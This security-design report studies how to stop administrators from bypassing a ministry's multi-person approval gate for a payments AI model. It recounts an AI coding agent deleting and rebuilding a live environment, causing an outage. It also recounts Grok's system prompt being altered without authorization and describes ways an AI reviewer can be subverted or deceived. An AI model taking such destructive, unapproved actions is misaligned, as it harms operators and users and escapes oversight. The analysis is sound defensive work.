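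The 2.3% figure is probably too high for administrators who act on their own initiative, because two corruptible people have to find each other and asking the wrong colleague could lead to a report. The ministry can make this harder by having the deployment tool choose the second person at random. If exactly two of the twelve are corruptible and one of them submits a bad change, the tool has a 1 in 11 chance of choosing the other. Clark and Wilson recommended random selection for this reason. The tool must also prevent the first engineer from withdrawing and resubmitting the request until it chooses the other corruptible person.

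### When administrators share a commander

Administrators in a ministry are unlikely to be independent. The same manager may decide their pay and promotion, and in a military unit they may be under orders. In the extreme case in the table, every arrangement fails 2% of the time. The commander's influence makes the approvers' quorum about 250 times as likely to fail as before, and requiring more signatures from the same chain of command doesn't help.

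In a more realistic case, somewhere in between, each administrator has an even chance of obeying a minister's improper order. With twelve administrators to ask, the minister will almost always find enough who obey. The chance that at least two obey is 99.7%, and the chance that at least three do is still 98%.

The minister is less likely to succeed if people who refuse may also expose the plan. Suppose the minister asks administrators one at a time, and each has a one-half chance of agreeing, a one-quarter chance of refusing quietly and a one-quarter chance of reporting the plan to someone able to stop it. After a quiet refusal, the minister can ask someone else. Since agreement is twice as likely as a report, the chance of finding one helper before anyone reports is 2/3. The chance is (2/3)², or 44%, for two helpers and 30% for three.

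These numbers are also invented, but they suggest that a second administrator protects against a leader mainly by making exposure more likely. As with alerts about an emergency account, this depends on the report reaching someone the minister can't dismiss. If the second administrator works for a court or a national audit office, the minister also has less power over that person's career and is less likely to get a refusal reversed. The second organisation would need its own technically capable staff, which is expensive, and would have to resist pressure to approve whatever the ministry sends.

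### The NSA after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as a system administrator, had taken from the US National Security Agency. At a House Select Intelligence Committee hearing, transcribed in *Disclosure of National Security Agency Surveillance Programs* (2013), the agency's director, Keith Alexander, called an administrator's misuse of authority "a huge problem" and explained that administrators help to run a system and set up its auditing. He said the agency was still working on a two-person rule for administrators and a way to block people from taking information out.

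According to The Washington Times (2013), Alexander told the committee that about 1,000 administrators had a similar level of access in certain sections, and most were contractors. At the invented rate of 2%, a group that size would include about 20 corruptible people. If administrators could choose their own partners, a two-person rule would offer very little protection. The rule would work much better if each site had its own small group, or if someone else chose the pairs.

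A month later, Alexander told a conference that the agency had developed a rule requiring two administrators to work simultaneously to reach key information, according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013). The security writer Schneier, in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, quotes a news report that the agency had locked the server rooms holding such data and required a team of two to enter. Alexander said that the rule would take time to spread because some 15,000 sites needed fixing, and that the Pentagon and other intelligence agencies would adopt the safeguards after the agency's pilot.

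Alexander's statements are good evidence that a well-funded security agency had let administrators acting alone access and remove its secrets, and that it considered requiring a second person worth the cost. Whether the rule worked is less clear from his statements, because he was defending his agency a few weeks after a scandal and described plans and early steps but reported no results. In 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had still not effectively reduced its number of privileged users and did not consistently secure its server racks.

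The agency's two-person rule protected the organisation from a disobedient administrator, and its leaders wanted the rule to succeed. A ministry might instead need a rule that protects the public from administrators who obey a leader. The agency's experience doesn't show whether a two-person rule can do that, although locked rooms and the presence of a second person would at least increase the number of people who knew what was being done.

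### Unauthorized changes to Grok

A chatbot's system prompt is a set of instructions from its developer that users normally don't see. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, the company's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The company reversed it.

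In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorization early on 14 May, circumventing its code review process. The company promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and said it would publish its prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

xAI didn't name the person responsible in May or explain how they got around the review, and outsiders can't check its account. But the admission that the process failed was embarrassing to the company, which makes that part more credible. On xAI's account, its review rule was a convention that at least one person could bypass. The official route to a new prompt may have needed two people, but the effective threshold was apparently one.

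Users discovered both changes because Grok's answers were public. At the ministry, an altered prompt might affect only how the model carries out payment orders, and few people would notice. The ministry should therefore treat the system prompt as part of the gate and require two people to change it. Publishing the prompt, as xAI promised, would let outsiders look for suspicious instructions, but they would still need a way to confirm that the published prompt was the one in use.

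### AI agents as administrators

AI agents now do some of the work of administrators, which can let changes go through without a second person's approval. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a live system the previous December. The agent deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on, which led to a 13-hour interruption. Employees told the newspaper that the company gave the agent the same permissions as its operator, and that the engineers hadn't needed the usual approval from a second person.

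Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI and blamed user error, specifically access controls that gave an engineer broader permissions than expected. It said that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, that Kiro by default asks for authorization before acting, and that the incident affected only a cost-tracking service in one of its two regions in mainland China. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems.

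The two accounts differ over how much responsibility the agent bears, but they are compatible on access. One engineer's permissions were enough for the agent to do the damage, and Amazon's remedy was to involve another human. When an agent acts on an engineer's instructions with the engineer's rights, the two count as one person toward the effective threshold.

Agents may also reduce the number of people who need to know about a change. A ministry that once needed twelve administrators might manage with four, which in the invented example lowers the chance that at least two are corruptible from 2.3% to 0.23%. But a leader who wanted to rebuild the gate secretly would then need fewer people to do the work, and fewer colleagues might notice.

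US government guidance has begun to address this. In the FedScoop opinion article *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, Gary Barlet writes that the 2026 *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) emphasises preventing the exploitation of authorized access and gives access control more attention than before. He also cites a US defence agency's finding that 44% of organisations surveyed had minimal or no visibility into what their AI agents were doing. Such an organisation can't tell how many people were involved in a change that an agent made.

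Barlet recommends watching for unusual behaviour as well as checking permissions, and limiting each agent to the connections it needs. He has an interest in this advice because his employer, Illumio, sells software for dividing networks in this way. The advice is sensible for containing an agent, or a thief with a stolen password. But an administrator who sets the limits can also widen them, so the ministry would need to require two people for changes to the limits too.

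### An AI as the second person

An AI is a tempting choice for the second approver because it can read every line of a change at any hour, and a manager's presence wouldn't intimidate it. If it counted as a person, a ministry could satisfy a two-person rule all night with one engineer on duty.

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as anyone who abuses an organisation's trust in a way that could do harm, and argue that the same definition can cover AI systems. They suggest judging an AI's trustworthiness by the qualities that matter in an employee, namely benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency, although they find the idea of benign intentions less clear-cut for AI. They also classify insiders by how far somebody else manipulates, directs or coerces them.

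The most important of these considerations for a second approver is whether someone else can control it. A colleague may give in to pressure from an administrator, who can rewrite an AI's instructions directly, as an employee did with Grok's. An AI reviewer with excellent judgement could still provide no protection against an engineer who edits its prompt, replaces its model or chooses what it reads.

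The effective threshold should therefore count the people who control the AI reviewer instead of the AI itself. If the engineer who submits a change can also alter the reviewer, the engineer and the reviewer count as one. If the national audit office runs the reviewer on its own machines, the engineer needs an accomplice there, and the two may count separately. That assumes the engineer can't trick the reviewer into approving the change. Such deception is a serious risk, given how often misleading descriptions fooled the models that Kodathala and colleagues tested. Several reviewers based on the same model would probably make the same mistakes, so adding copies gives little extra protection.

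An AI reviewer is more useful as an extra check that can delay a change but cannot replace either of the two human approvals. It might notice that a routine update also alters the key table, and hold the update until a third person looks at it. If an administrator disables or deceives the reviewer, the change still needs two people's approval. False alarms would slow some repairs, so the ministry should let one person shut down the model without the reviewer's agreement, as with the limited emergency tool.

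## Zero-trust designs and the removal of standing access

A two-person rule shares out administrator rights without reducing them. An organisation can also withhold these rights from its engineers most of the time, or make every change through software so that nobody logs in to the machines. Both practices fit into a wider approach called zero trust, which the US Department of Defense is now adopting. The approach is narrower than its name, which suggests a system that trusts nobody, including its administrators.

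### What zero trust checks

Many organisations used to defend the edge of their network and let anyone who had signed in reach a broad range of systems inside it. An attacker who got past the edge could then move from one machine to the next. The NIST publication *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) assumes instead that an attacker is already on the network. A request from an office desk should therefore face the same checks as one from a hotel. Access to one system should not give access to another, and users should get only the rights their task needs.

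The design has three main components. The policy engine decides whether to allow a request, using the organisation's rules and information about the user, the device and current threats. The policy administrator, a program rather than a person, carries out that decision by creating a session credential and sending the enforcement point a command to open or close the connection. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource and monitors the connection. NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, part of a later practice guide, keeps the same three components.

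The ministry's gate already contains a policy engine, the code that counts signatures. The ministry would complete the design by adding a program that issues a credential for each approved command and a filter that rejects any command without one.

| Component | In the ministry | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | The code that counts valid signatures, with the value of k and the key table | Anyone with root on the gate's machine, cluster-admin, or the right to deploy the gate's code |
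| Policy administrator | The program that issues a credential for an approved command | Anyone who can alter the program or use its signing key |
| Enforcement point | The filter in front of the inference server | Anyone with root on the inference machine, or cluster-admin |
| Sources of information | The identity system, the records of approvers' devices, and the clock | The identity administrator, the device administrator, or anyone with root on the gate's machine |

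Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of decisions on each request, but under their principles a system grants access one session at a time and may rely on a check made "sometime recently". That would be too loose for the ministry, because an official could use a session opened for an approved command to send a second, unapproved one. Each credential should therefore be valid for one exact command.

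The position of the enforcement point also matters. Rose and colleagues call the space behind it the implicit trust zone and advise making that zone as small as possible. They compare it to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed the same security check. If the ministry put its filter at the edge of the cluster, a program that a cluster-admin started inside the cluster would already be in the trust zone. With the filter directly in front of the inference server, an engineer would gain nothing by opening a new network route to the server, because a command sent along that route would arrive without a credential. Someone with root on the inference machine would still be inside the trust zone.

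### Administrators of the policy engine

Rose and colleagues call the policy engine and the policy administrator the key components of the enterprise. They warn that any administrator who can configure the engine's rules may be able to make unapproved changes, and that a compromised policy administrator could admit a device that the rules exclude. They recommend configuring and monitoring both components properly, logging every configuration change, and making those changes subject to audit. These measures help people find an unapproved change afterwards but don't prevent it.

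Zero-trust designs are expected to work better against insiders who are not root administrators. A dishonest employee can reach only what their own account permits, and the policy engine may detect and refuse unusual requests. This is a real restriction on a clerk in the personnel department, who can misuse personnel records but can't reach the model. It restricts a platform engineer much less, because changing the gate is part of the engineer's ordinary work.

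Zero trust removes trust based on network location but keeps trust in the components that make and enforce access decisions. It can also concentrate that trust. In November 2026, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the US military's shared computing, was seeking a company to build a prototype identity system for the whole Defense Department. The agency calls such a system "the critical first layer" of its zero-trust design (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). One well-run system is probably safer against outsiders than dozens of neglected ones, but its administrators could impersonate far more people.

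### Rights that expire

Standing access means privileges that a person holds all the time. An engineer with standing root on the gate's machine keeps that access while she is asleep or on holiday, and anyone who steals her credentials gets it too.

The usual alternative to standing access is just-in-time access. An engineer who needs to repair a machine asks an access service for root on that machine and gives a reason. A colleague reads the request and approves it. The service then issues a credential that expires after an hour, and records who asked, who approved and what the engineer did. A related practice, just-enough administration, limits the credential to the functions the task requires.

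Suppose each of the ministry's twelve administrators needs root for two hours a week. With standing access, all twelve accounts always have root. With temporary access, an average of 12 × 2/168, or one-seventh, of an account has root at any moment, so a stolen password usually won't give a thief root. Temporary access protects much less against a dishonest administrator, who can choose when to request it. If the service grants requests automatically, any of the twelve can still get root alone, so the effective threshold remains one. Requiring a colleague's approval raises it to two, provided that nobody who runs the access service can grant rights without that approval.

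The Department of Defense includes the "removal of permanent administrator/elevated privileges" in its list of zero-trust capabilities. Its organisations must reach a "target level" of zero trust by 30 September 2027. One requirement for that level, reproduced in Microsoft's *DoD Zero Trust Strategy for the user pillar*, is that administrators get just-in-time and just-enough rights in every application where possible.

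In *User Pillar*, the National Security Agency (NSA) tells organisations to move privileged users to a central access service, keep the passwords of privileged accounts in a vault, and grant rights only for set periods. Emergency accounts should come under the same service where the application supports it. NSA also wants to keep the service's administrators away from its monitoring and audit functions. It asks for separate credentials for each task, but these are not enough if one person holds both the administrative and the audit credentials.

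Approval by a colleague is harder to find in this guidance. In NSA's example, an administrator asks for access to a critical database, and the access service compares the request with past patterns and grants it without involving a second person. NSA places "real-time approvals" in a later phase, beyond the target level. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) mentions only that guidelines for that phase may follow. A slide in *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025), from the Pentagon's zero-trust office, apparently puts the advanced level for ordinary IT systems in fiscal 2032. A defence organisation could therefore meet the 2027 deadline and still have a gate like the ministry's that one administrator could defeat alone.

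NSA also allows exceptions for applications that can't work with the access service, if the organisation documents the risks and reassesses them periodically. This is realistic for old software, but if the ministry made an exception for the storage that holds the model's weights, the storage administrators would keep standing access to the weights.

### Google's Zero Touch Prod

Temporary access still gives a person more power than the task needs. In *Zero Touch Prod*, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) describe how Google tried to avoid this in the production systems that serve its users. Every change had to be made by automation, checked by software beforehand, or made by an engineer through an audited break-glass route.

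Their reasons mostly concern accidents. For example, an engineer might try to shut down a service in a cluster that has no users, but mistype the cluster's name or paste the command into the wrong window. Another might write a quick script to delete old data and, through an error, delete current data on every machine. Their reasons also include attacks by a malicious engineer or by someone who has stolen an engineer's credentials.

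To estimate the benefit, they decided which kinds of outage the rule could affect, classified a sample of Google's written reviews of past failures, and extrapolated to the rest. They concluded that the rule could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages in scope, and that the savings were well above the cost of adopting it. The slides omit the criteria and the sample size, and the people making the estimate were promoting the system. The estimate is reasonable evidence that removing direct access can pay for itself by reducing accidents, but the ministry can learn little from it about how often the rule would stop sabotage.

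Before the change, the engineers responsible for a service could alter it directly and read its users' data. Google first restricted what they could run. The system that starts programs checks that colleagues have reviewed the source code and settings, and that the build is traceable to that code. This resembles the ministry's signed-image rule but also covers settings. An engineer acting alone can still shut the service down or return it to an old version with a known security flaw.

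To close that gap, engineers send their requests through a "safe proxy", a program that carries out a restricted set of actions and logs who asked for each one, when and why. The proxy also limits how quickly requests can run. For the ministry, this limit would make it hard to copy the weights, which are very large files, but would not affect a command to suspend payments, which takes only one short request.

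A proxy alone still lets one engineer act without anyone else's approval, so Google's design adds an approval service. The proxy sends the request to this service, which notifies the people who may approve it. The proxy carries out the request only after one of them reviews and approves it. The approver sees the specific action, not just a request for an hour of root access.

The new software can fail, so Czapiński and Wolafka provide a way around each part. If the approval service is down, an engineer can act alone after giving a justification, though doing so should probably alert the security staff. If the proxy is down, an engineer can ask for temporary membership of the group that has direct access. The old access rights therefore still exist, and whoever controls the group's membership can grant them.

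### Operating systems without a shell

An organisation can go further and remove the means of logging in. Most servers have a shell, the program that accepts an administrator's typed commands. Talos Linux, an operating system built to run Kubernetes, has neither a shell nor a remote login service. Administrators instead send it requests through a programming interface, for example to restart the machine or install a new version. Amazon's Bottlerocket also leaves the shell out of its basic system, although an administrator can turn on a separate container that provides one.

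On a machine whose operating system has no shell or SSH, such as Talos Linux, an engineer can't log in and edit the gate's key table, which also removes many opportunities for mistakes. But the operating system still has full rights over the machine, so anyone who can replace it indirectly has those rights too. Someone with the Talos administrator credential can install a different system image. A cluster-admin may still be able to start a privileged container, and the owner of the cloud account can start the machine from another disk.

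### The pipeline as the new point of control

When nobody logs in, changes to the gate arrive through a deployment pipeline. An engineer proposes new source code and a colleague reviews it. The build system turns the code into an image and signs it, and a deployment tool installs the image in the cluster.

Any one of several people might defeat the gate without having root on its machine. The administrators of the code repository decide whose review counts. The operators of the build system can produce an image that differs from the reviewed code. The deployment tool holds credentials strong enough to replace the gate, and its operators may be able to use those credentials. The people who run the approval service may be able to make it report an approval that nobody gave.

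The SolarWinds attackers exploited the company's build system. Their software replaced a source file while the product was compiling, so a reviewer who read every line in the repository would have found nothing wrong, and the finished release carried the company's genuine signature.

The ministry could guard against this by having a second organisation build the same code. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces an identical file, the two images should have the same digest. The signed-image rule could then require a signature from both organisations, so a dishonest build operator would need an accomplice in the other organisation. This would not help if the repository's administrators had weakened the review rules, because both organisations would build the same bad code. Changes to those rules and any work on the machines that run the pipeline also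 need two people.

The US military is moving more control into software authorization systems. Its list of capabilities includes approved sources of code and automated authorization through deployment pipelines. In February 2026, the Department of War's *In the News* announced an automated process to replace a decades-old paper form for requesting access to computer systems. The new process should be quicker and easier to search, but an administrator of the software may be able to create an approval without forging a signature.

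AI agents may soon operate parts of these pipelines. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, the head of DISA, said in November 2026 that the department must automate configuration changes to keep up with attackers who use AI, but that it must simplify its systems first (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that a software agent might need only an API key, a fixed string of characters, to do work for which a human must pass multifactor authentication. Someone who steals the key can pose as the agent, and someone who can send the agent requests may trick it into using its rights on their behalf. The ministry should therefore treat anyone who can read a deployment agent's key as an administrator of the gate.

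### A smaller group of administrators

Google's proxy design leaves fewer people with dangerous access. Czapiński and Wolafka assume that each service needs 14 engineers, so 100 services need 1,400. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 75%. If only the 14 engineers who run the proxy have that access, the chance is about 1.4%. This comparison somewhat overstates the proxy's advantage, since a mistake by one of those 14 could affect all 100 services at once.

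A small group also has fewer potentially dishonest members, but 14 people, like the ministry's 12 administrators, are still too many for each to hold full power alone. The ministry gains most by applying the two-person rule to the few people who run the pipeline, because this covers the whole system with much less effort than pairing every engineer.

A small group is also easier for a leader to control, so the ministry could put the approval service or the second build system under another body, such as the national audit office.

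The ministry could also make the pipeline wait two days after a change to the gate is approved before installing it, and notify all five approvers when the wait begins. An administrator could then no longer install an altered gate, use it and restore the original within an hour, at least through the pipeline. Urgent security fixes would have to wait too, although the ministry could shut down the model in the meantime if the flaw was serious enough. That is a considerable drawback for a system that handles payments, so two days may be too long.

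The clearest benefit of removing standing access is easier detection of misuse. When administrators log in every day, a malicious login looks like any other. Once repairs and updates normally go through the pipeline, any direct login to the gate's machine is a reason to investigate, and there will be few false alarms. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest tracking how many people belong to production groups and how often staff use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. If the second number rises, engineers are probably treating them as a normal way to work.

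## Whether software alone can resist the administrator of its machine

Withdrawing standing access reduces the number of people who can alter the ministry's gate, but an administrator still controls the machines that enforce the withdrawal. A gate is purely software if its guarantee doesn't depend on any hardware outside that administrator's control. An ordinary server adds nothing to the guarantee, because its processor runs whatever the administrator installs. A gate that relied on a chip holding a key the server's owner can't read would no longer be purely software.

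### Limits on root

On an ordinary Linux machine, root can override the permissions on any file. Mandatory access control, best known through SELinux and AppArmor, adds rules that root's programs must obey too. The ministry could write a rule that lets only the deployment tool change the gate's table of public keys. Neither an engineer signed in as root nor a thief with the root password could then edit the table.

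The kernel, the core program of the operating system, enforces these rules. Whoever writes and loads the policy can also loosen it. A strict policy can deny this power to everyone who signs in normally, so that changing the rules means restarting the machine with different settings. Whoever manages the machine's startup then controls the rules. Root might also try to change the running kernel so that it ignores the policy.

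Kernel lockdown, added in Linux 5.4, is meant to prevent even an administrator from tampering with the running kernel. According to Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*, it blocks direct access to the kernel's memory and restricts the use of hardware devices to reach it indirectly. The kernel then loads only modules that are signed or whose files pass a separate integrity check. Lockdown also forbids unencrypted hibernation, which would leave a copy of the kernel's memory on a disk.

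Lockdown protects the kernel but not the programs that run on it, so root can still replace the gate unless a mandatory access rule forbids it. Using both would restrict root considerably, but lockdown works only if the kernel was built with it and the startup settings don't leave it out. On some machines, it turns on automatically when they start in Secure Boot mode, in which the firmware runs only signed software. Whoever controls the firmware settings may be able to turn Secure Boot off or add their own signing key. On rented machines, that is probably the cloud account's owner or the provider.

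A hypervisor runs beneath operating systems and divides one computer into several virtual machines. If the gate has a virtual machine to itself, root in a neighbouring one can't reach it. Windows uses a hypervisor in a similar way within a single system, to reserve memory for a small "Secure Kernel" and for protected programs called enclaves. Ordinary Windows programs can't read that memory, but the Secure Kernel can always read the enclaves. Whoever administers a hypervisor can also usually pause a virtual machine, copy its memory and disks, and later restore the copy.

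These limits can stop someone who has only root, but not the person who configures the layer underneath. In a small team, the same engineer may have both kinds of access. Kubernetes policies loaded from files have the same weakness.

### What vendors promise

Microsoft writes in its criteria for issuing Windows security updates that "Administrator-to-kernel is not a security boundary". It counts administrators as part of the trusted computing base because they can disable security features and uninstall updates. Microsoft therefore does not, by default, issue a security update for a new way for an administrator to get into the ordinary Windows kernel. It does promise to defend the newer boundary around the Secure Kernel.

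Microsoft also sells Shielded Virtual Machines, a feature meant to protect a virtual machine's secrets from malicious administrators of the host. This is close to what the ministry wants. But Microsoft classifies the feature as "defense-in-depth", its term for protections that help without giving a robust guarantee, because it depends on administrators being unable to compromise the kernel.

HashiCorp's Vault is a widely used program that stores passwords and keys for other programs. The ministry might keep the key to its encrypted weights there. According to HashiCorp's *Security model*, Vault is not meant to protect against someone who can examine its memory while it runs, execute code on its host, write to its configuration or fully control its storage. It can't protect against someone who can examine its memory because it must hold sensitive data there to work, according to HashiCorp's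 *production hardening* guide.

The *Threat Model* for EdgeX Foundry, an open-source project for managing industrial devices, similarly concedes that "the privileged administrator can bypass all access controls" and assumes that nobody holds such privileges without authorization.

These documents define what the vendors will defend, so they don't prove that a stronger defence is impossible. Vendors also have a reason to promise little, since each promise obliges them to fix more flaws. But claiming more protection helps them sell their products, so it is significant that they plainly exclude the administrator.

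### Copying, altering and restoring

The case against a purely software gate rests on what an administrator can do to any program. Write s for everything stored on the machine, including the gate's program, its settings, the contents of memory and the record of used approvals. Write x for whatever the program receives while it runs, including the time and any random numbers. The program's result, y, depends on nothing else:

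> y = F(s, x)

An administrator can save the program's state s, run the program on an approved command, restore s, and run it again. On the second run, the approval is again recorded as unused. The program can't detect the repeat, because any counter it reads is part of s and any clock it reads is part of its input x. The same method defeats a daily limit on commands or a rule that locks the gate after three failed attempts.

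Encrypting a stored record doesn't stop a storage administrator from replacing it with an older copy. HashiCorp's Vault encrypts everything it stores and attaches a value that reveals tampering, so altering a record causes an error. But an older copy is a genuine record, so it passes the check. HashiCorp acknowledges that somebody who controls the storage could save a copy in a known state and restore it later.

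Copying and restoring don't require the administrator to understand the program. Altering it does, but the part of the ministry's gate that counts signatures is short and easy to find. Taking the weights is even simpler. The inference server can keep them encrypted on disk, but it has to decrypt them to use them, and root can read its memory. The computer scientists Tygar and Yee noted that encrypting software doesn't prevent copying, for the same reason: the user's machine must decrypt it in memory to run it. They concluded that secure systems need protected hardware.

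An outside service that gives the gate the time or a count of past commands constrains the administrator only if it also holds something the computation can't proceed without, such as a key. Otherwise, the administrator can remove the code that consults the service. If the computation does need the service, the gate depends on a second administrative domain.

Another reply is that the argument assumes the administrator can separate the check from the model. If nobody could separate them, altering the check would destroy the model too. Cryptographers have studied whether software can be built this way.

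### Hiding the check inside the program

Suppose the ministry put the signature check and the weights into one program, which takes a signed command and returns the model's answer only if at least three signatures are valid. The ministry would then use what cryptographers call obfuscation to scramble the program so that anyone could run it but nobody could learn anything from its code. An administrator who copied the program would still need three valid signatures for every answer.

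Ideal obfuscation would turn a program into a "virtual black box", meaning that anything a person can efficiently work out from the scrambled code, they could also work out by running the program and looking at its answers. In 2001, a group of cryptographers proved that no method can do this for every program. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) gives the full proof.

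The idea behind the proof uses two programs, a lock and a tester. The lock contains a secret password and a secret reply. It gives the reply to anyone who enters the password and outputs zero otherwise. The tester takes a program as input, runs it on the password, and reports whether the secret reply comes back. A person who has the lock's code can give it to the tester, which will report a match however thoroughly someone has scrambled the code. A person who can only run the lock will never guess the password and has no code to give the tester, so they can't distinguish the lock from a program that always outputs zero. The code therefore reveals something that running the program does not. The full proof combines the two into a single program whose entire source anyone can recover from any working version.

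The result rules out a universal method of obfuscation, but it doesn't settle the ministry's case. Barak and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether some useful class of programs can be obfuscated. The impossibility holds even if the scrambled program may occasionally give a wrong answer. Under common assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, it also holds for circuits of fixed depth whose units add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold, a structure resembling a simple neural network. There are also signature schemes, secure by the usual definition, whose private key anyone can extract from any program that signs with it. So the ministry couldn't assume that a signing key hidden in a scrambled gate was safe just because the signature scheme was secure.

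The proof does not rule out a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, their scrambled versions must look alike. The scrambled code therefore reveals no more than any other program of about the same size that does the same job. For the ministry, this would guarantee that no other method could hide the weights better at that size, but not that the weights would stay hidden. Cryptographers have found ways to build this kind of obfuscation from plausible assumptions, but the known constructions are far too slow for a program with billions of weights.

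Even with perfect obfuscation, whoever prepared the obfuscated program would have had the original weights and might have kept a copy. An administrator could also reuse an old approval by restoring an earlier version of the record of used approvals, so the payment system would have to keep its own record to detect the reuse.

### Locking the weights to a quorum

Witness encryption locks a message to a mathematical statement instead of a key, and anyone who has a proof of the statement (the witness) can unlock the message. The ministry could encrypt its weights under the statement "at least three of these five public keys have validly signed a command", with three signatures serving as the proof. No server would need to store a decryption key, so root would have nothing to steal before the first approval.

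The basic security guarantee of witness encryption is that nobody can learn the message if the statement it is locked to is false and so has no proof. Valid signatures on every possible command exist as numbers before anyone computes them, so the ministry's statement is always true and the guarantee doesn't apply. The ministry would need a stronger kind of witness encryption, in which anyone able to unlock the message must actually have the signatures. This kind rests on stronger assumptions, and general constructions are impractical. Efficient versions exist for some signature schemes, but they lock a message to signatures on a text fixed in advance, and the ministry doesn't know its future commands.

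Even if the mathematics works, the server has the decrypted weights in memory after the first approval, and an administrator can copy them. The administrator can then run the model on any command without a signature. Witness encryption would therefore protect a model that the ministry keeps in reserve and has never used, but not one that it uses every week. To protect a model in regular use, the weights would also have to stay hidden during the computation.

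### Programs that run only once

Suppose the ministry wanted each approval to produce a program that could carry out one command and then never work again. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) defines programs of this kind, which the holder can run on a single input of their choice and which reveal nothing beyond the result. The paper points out that ordinary software can't achieve this, because "software can always be copied and run again". The copying argument applies here too, however well anyone hides the code.

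Their solution adds a simple memory device that stores two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. The user enters a single bit, and the device releases the matching key and never the other. The software is an encrypted version of the program that needs one key for each bit of the input. Once the user has chosen an input, they can't get the keys needed for any other input. Copying the software doesn't get around this, because the copy needs the same keys.

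Goldwasser and colleagues try to assume as little as possible about this device. They allow someone to read everything the device has used, but the unused key must stay secret and nobody may be able to reset the one bit that records whether the device has already released a key. The ministry's gate needs similar protection at a larger scale, because to prevent reuse of an approval it must keep some record that its own administrator can't set back.

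The scheme needs roughly one such memory for each bit of input, so a 500-character command, at eight bits per character, would use about 4,000. According to a blog post with the same title, *One-Time Programs* (2022), the required hardware doesn't exist as a product. The post describes research into whether the secure chips in phones and cloud services could be used instead.

### Splitting the weights among separate hosts

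The copying argument applies to a machine that holds everything needed to run the model. An organisation can avoid it by making sure that no single machine does, and the strongest case for software relies on this. Such a gate isn't purely software from any one administrator's point of view, because it depends on other organisations' servers, but those can be ordinary servers with no special chips.

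Secret sharing splits a number into pieces, called shares, so that a chosen number of them together reveal it and any smaller group reveals nothing. Suppose one of the model's weights is 7, and the ministry wants any two of three hosts to be able to recover it. To keep the example small, all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The ministry picks a random slope, here 4, and draws the line

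> f(x) = 7 + 4x (mod 11).

Host 1 receives f(1) = 0, host 2 receives f(2) = 4, and host 3 receives f(3) = 8. The secret weight is the height of the line at x = 0. Combining the shares of hosts 1 and 2 gives a slope of 4, so stepping back from host 1's share gives 0 − 4, which is 7 modulo 11. Host 1's share alone gives only one point on the line. A weight of 1 with a slope of 10 would fit that point, as would a weight of 2 with a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possible weights. Even unlimited computing power could not narrow them down from this share alone.

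The hosts can also calculate with the weight while it remains split, without any of them learning it. Suppose the model has to multiply the weight by an input of 3. Each host multiplies its own share by 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 11, which gives 0, 1 and 2. These results lie on a new line, whose height at x = 0 is 10. This matches the true answer, 7 × 3 = 21, which also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11.

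Multiplying two secret numbers is harder because the product of two lines is a parabola, which takes three shares to determine instead of two. The hosts therefore have to exchange messages to turn the result back into a line. If it takes q shares to reveal a secret, this method of multiplication needs 2q − 1 hosts, or three for q = 2 and five for q = 3.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own data private. *SecFormer* (2024) is a system for running language models this way, using two servers. The model's owner sends each server one share of the weights, the client sends each server one share of the request, and the client alone combines the two shares of the answer.

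The ministry could give one host to its own engineers, one to the national audit office and one to a court. Each host would run its own gate, with its own copy of the five public keys, and would join a computation only after checking three signatures. An administrator who replaced the gate on one host would gain nothing, because the other two hosts would not take part. With q = 2, two dishonest administrators could pool their shares and rebuild the weights, so the effective threshold would be two. Keeping the threshold at three would require five hosts.

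Such designs must handle administrators who cheat. Most published systems assume "semi-honest" parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. A dishonest administrator might instead send a false share to change the result. This is easy to detect in simple cases. If host 3 reported 5 instead of 2 in the multiplication above, the three points would no longer lie on a line. With only two hosts, the false share would go undetected because any two points lie on a line. Protocols that resist active cheating exist, but they require considerably more computation and communication.

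### What a split model costs

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running language models on hidden data. It collects published performance figures for four leading systems and projects them to larger models. The table gives the time to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. An unprotected model with 70 billion weights takes tens of milliseconds per token.

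| System | Who takes part | 7–13 billion weights (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties, and a dealer who prepares random data | 23–38 seconds | About 2 minutes | About 6 minutes |
| PUMA | Three parties | 164 seconds | About 27 minutes | About 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | Two parties | 832 seconds | About 2.3 hours | About 13 hours |
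| NEXUS, for a single request | A server that computes on encrypted data | About 28 minutes | About 4 hours | About 23 hours |

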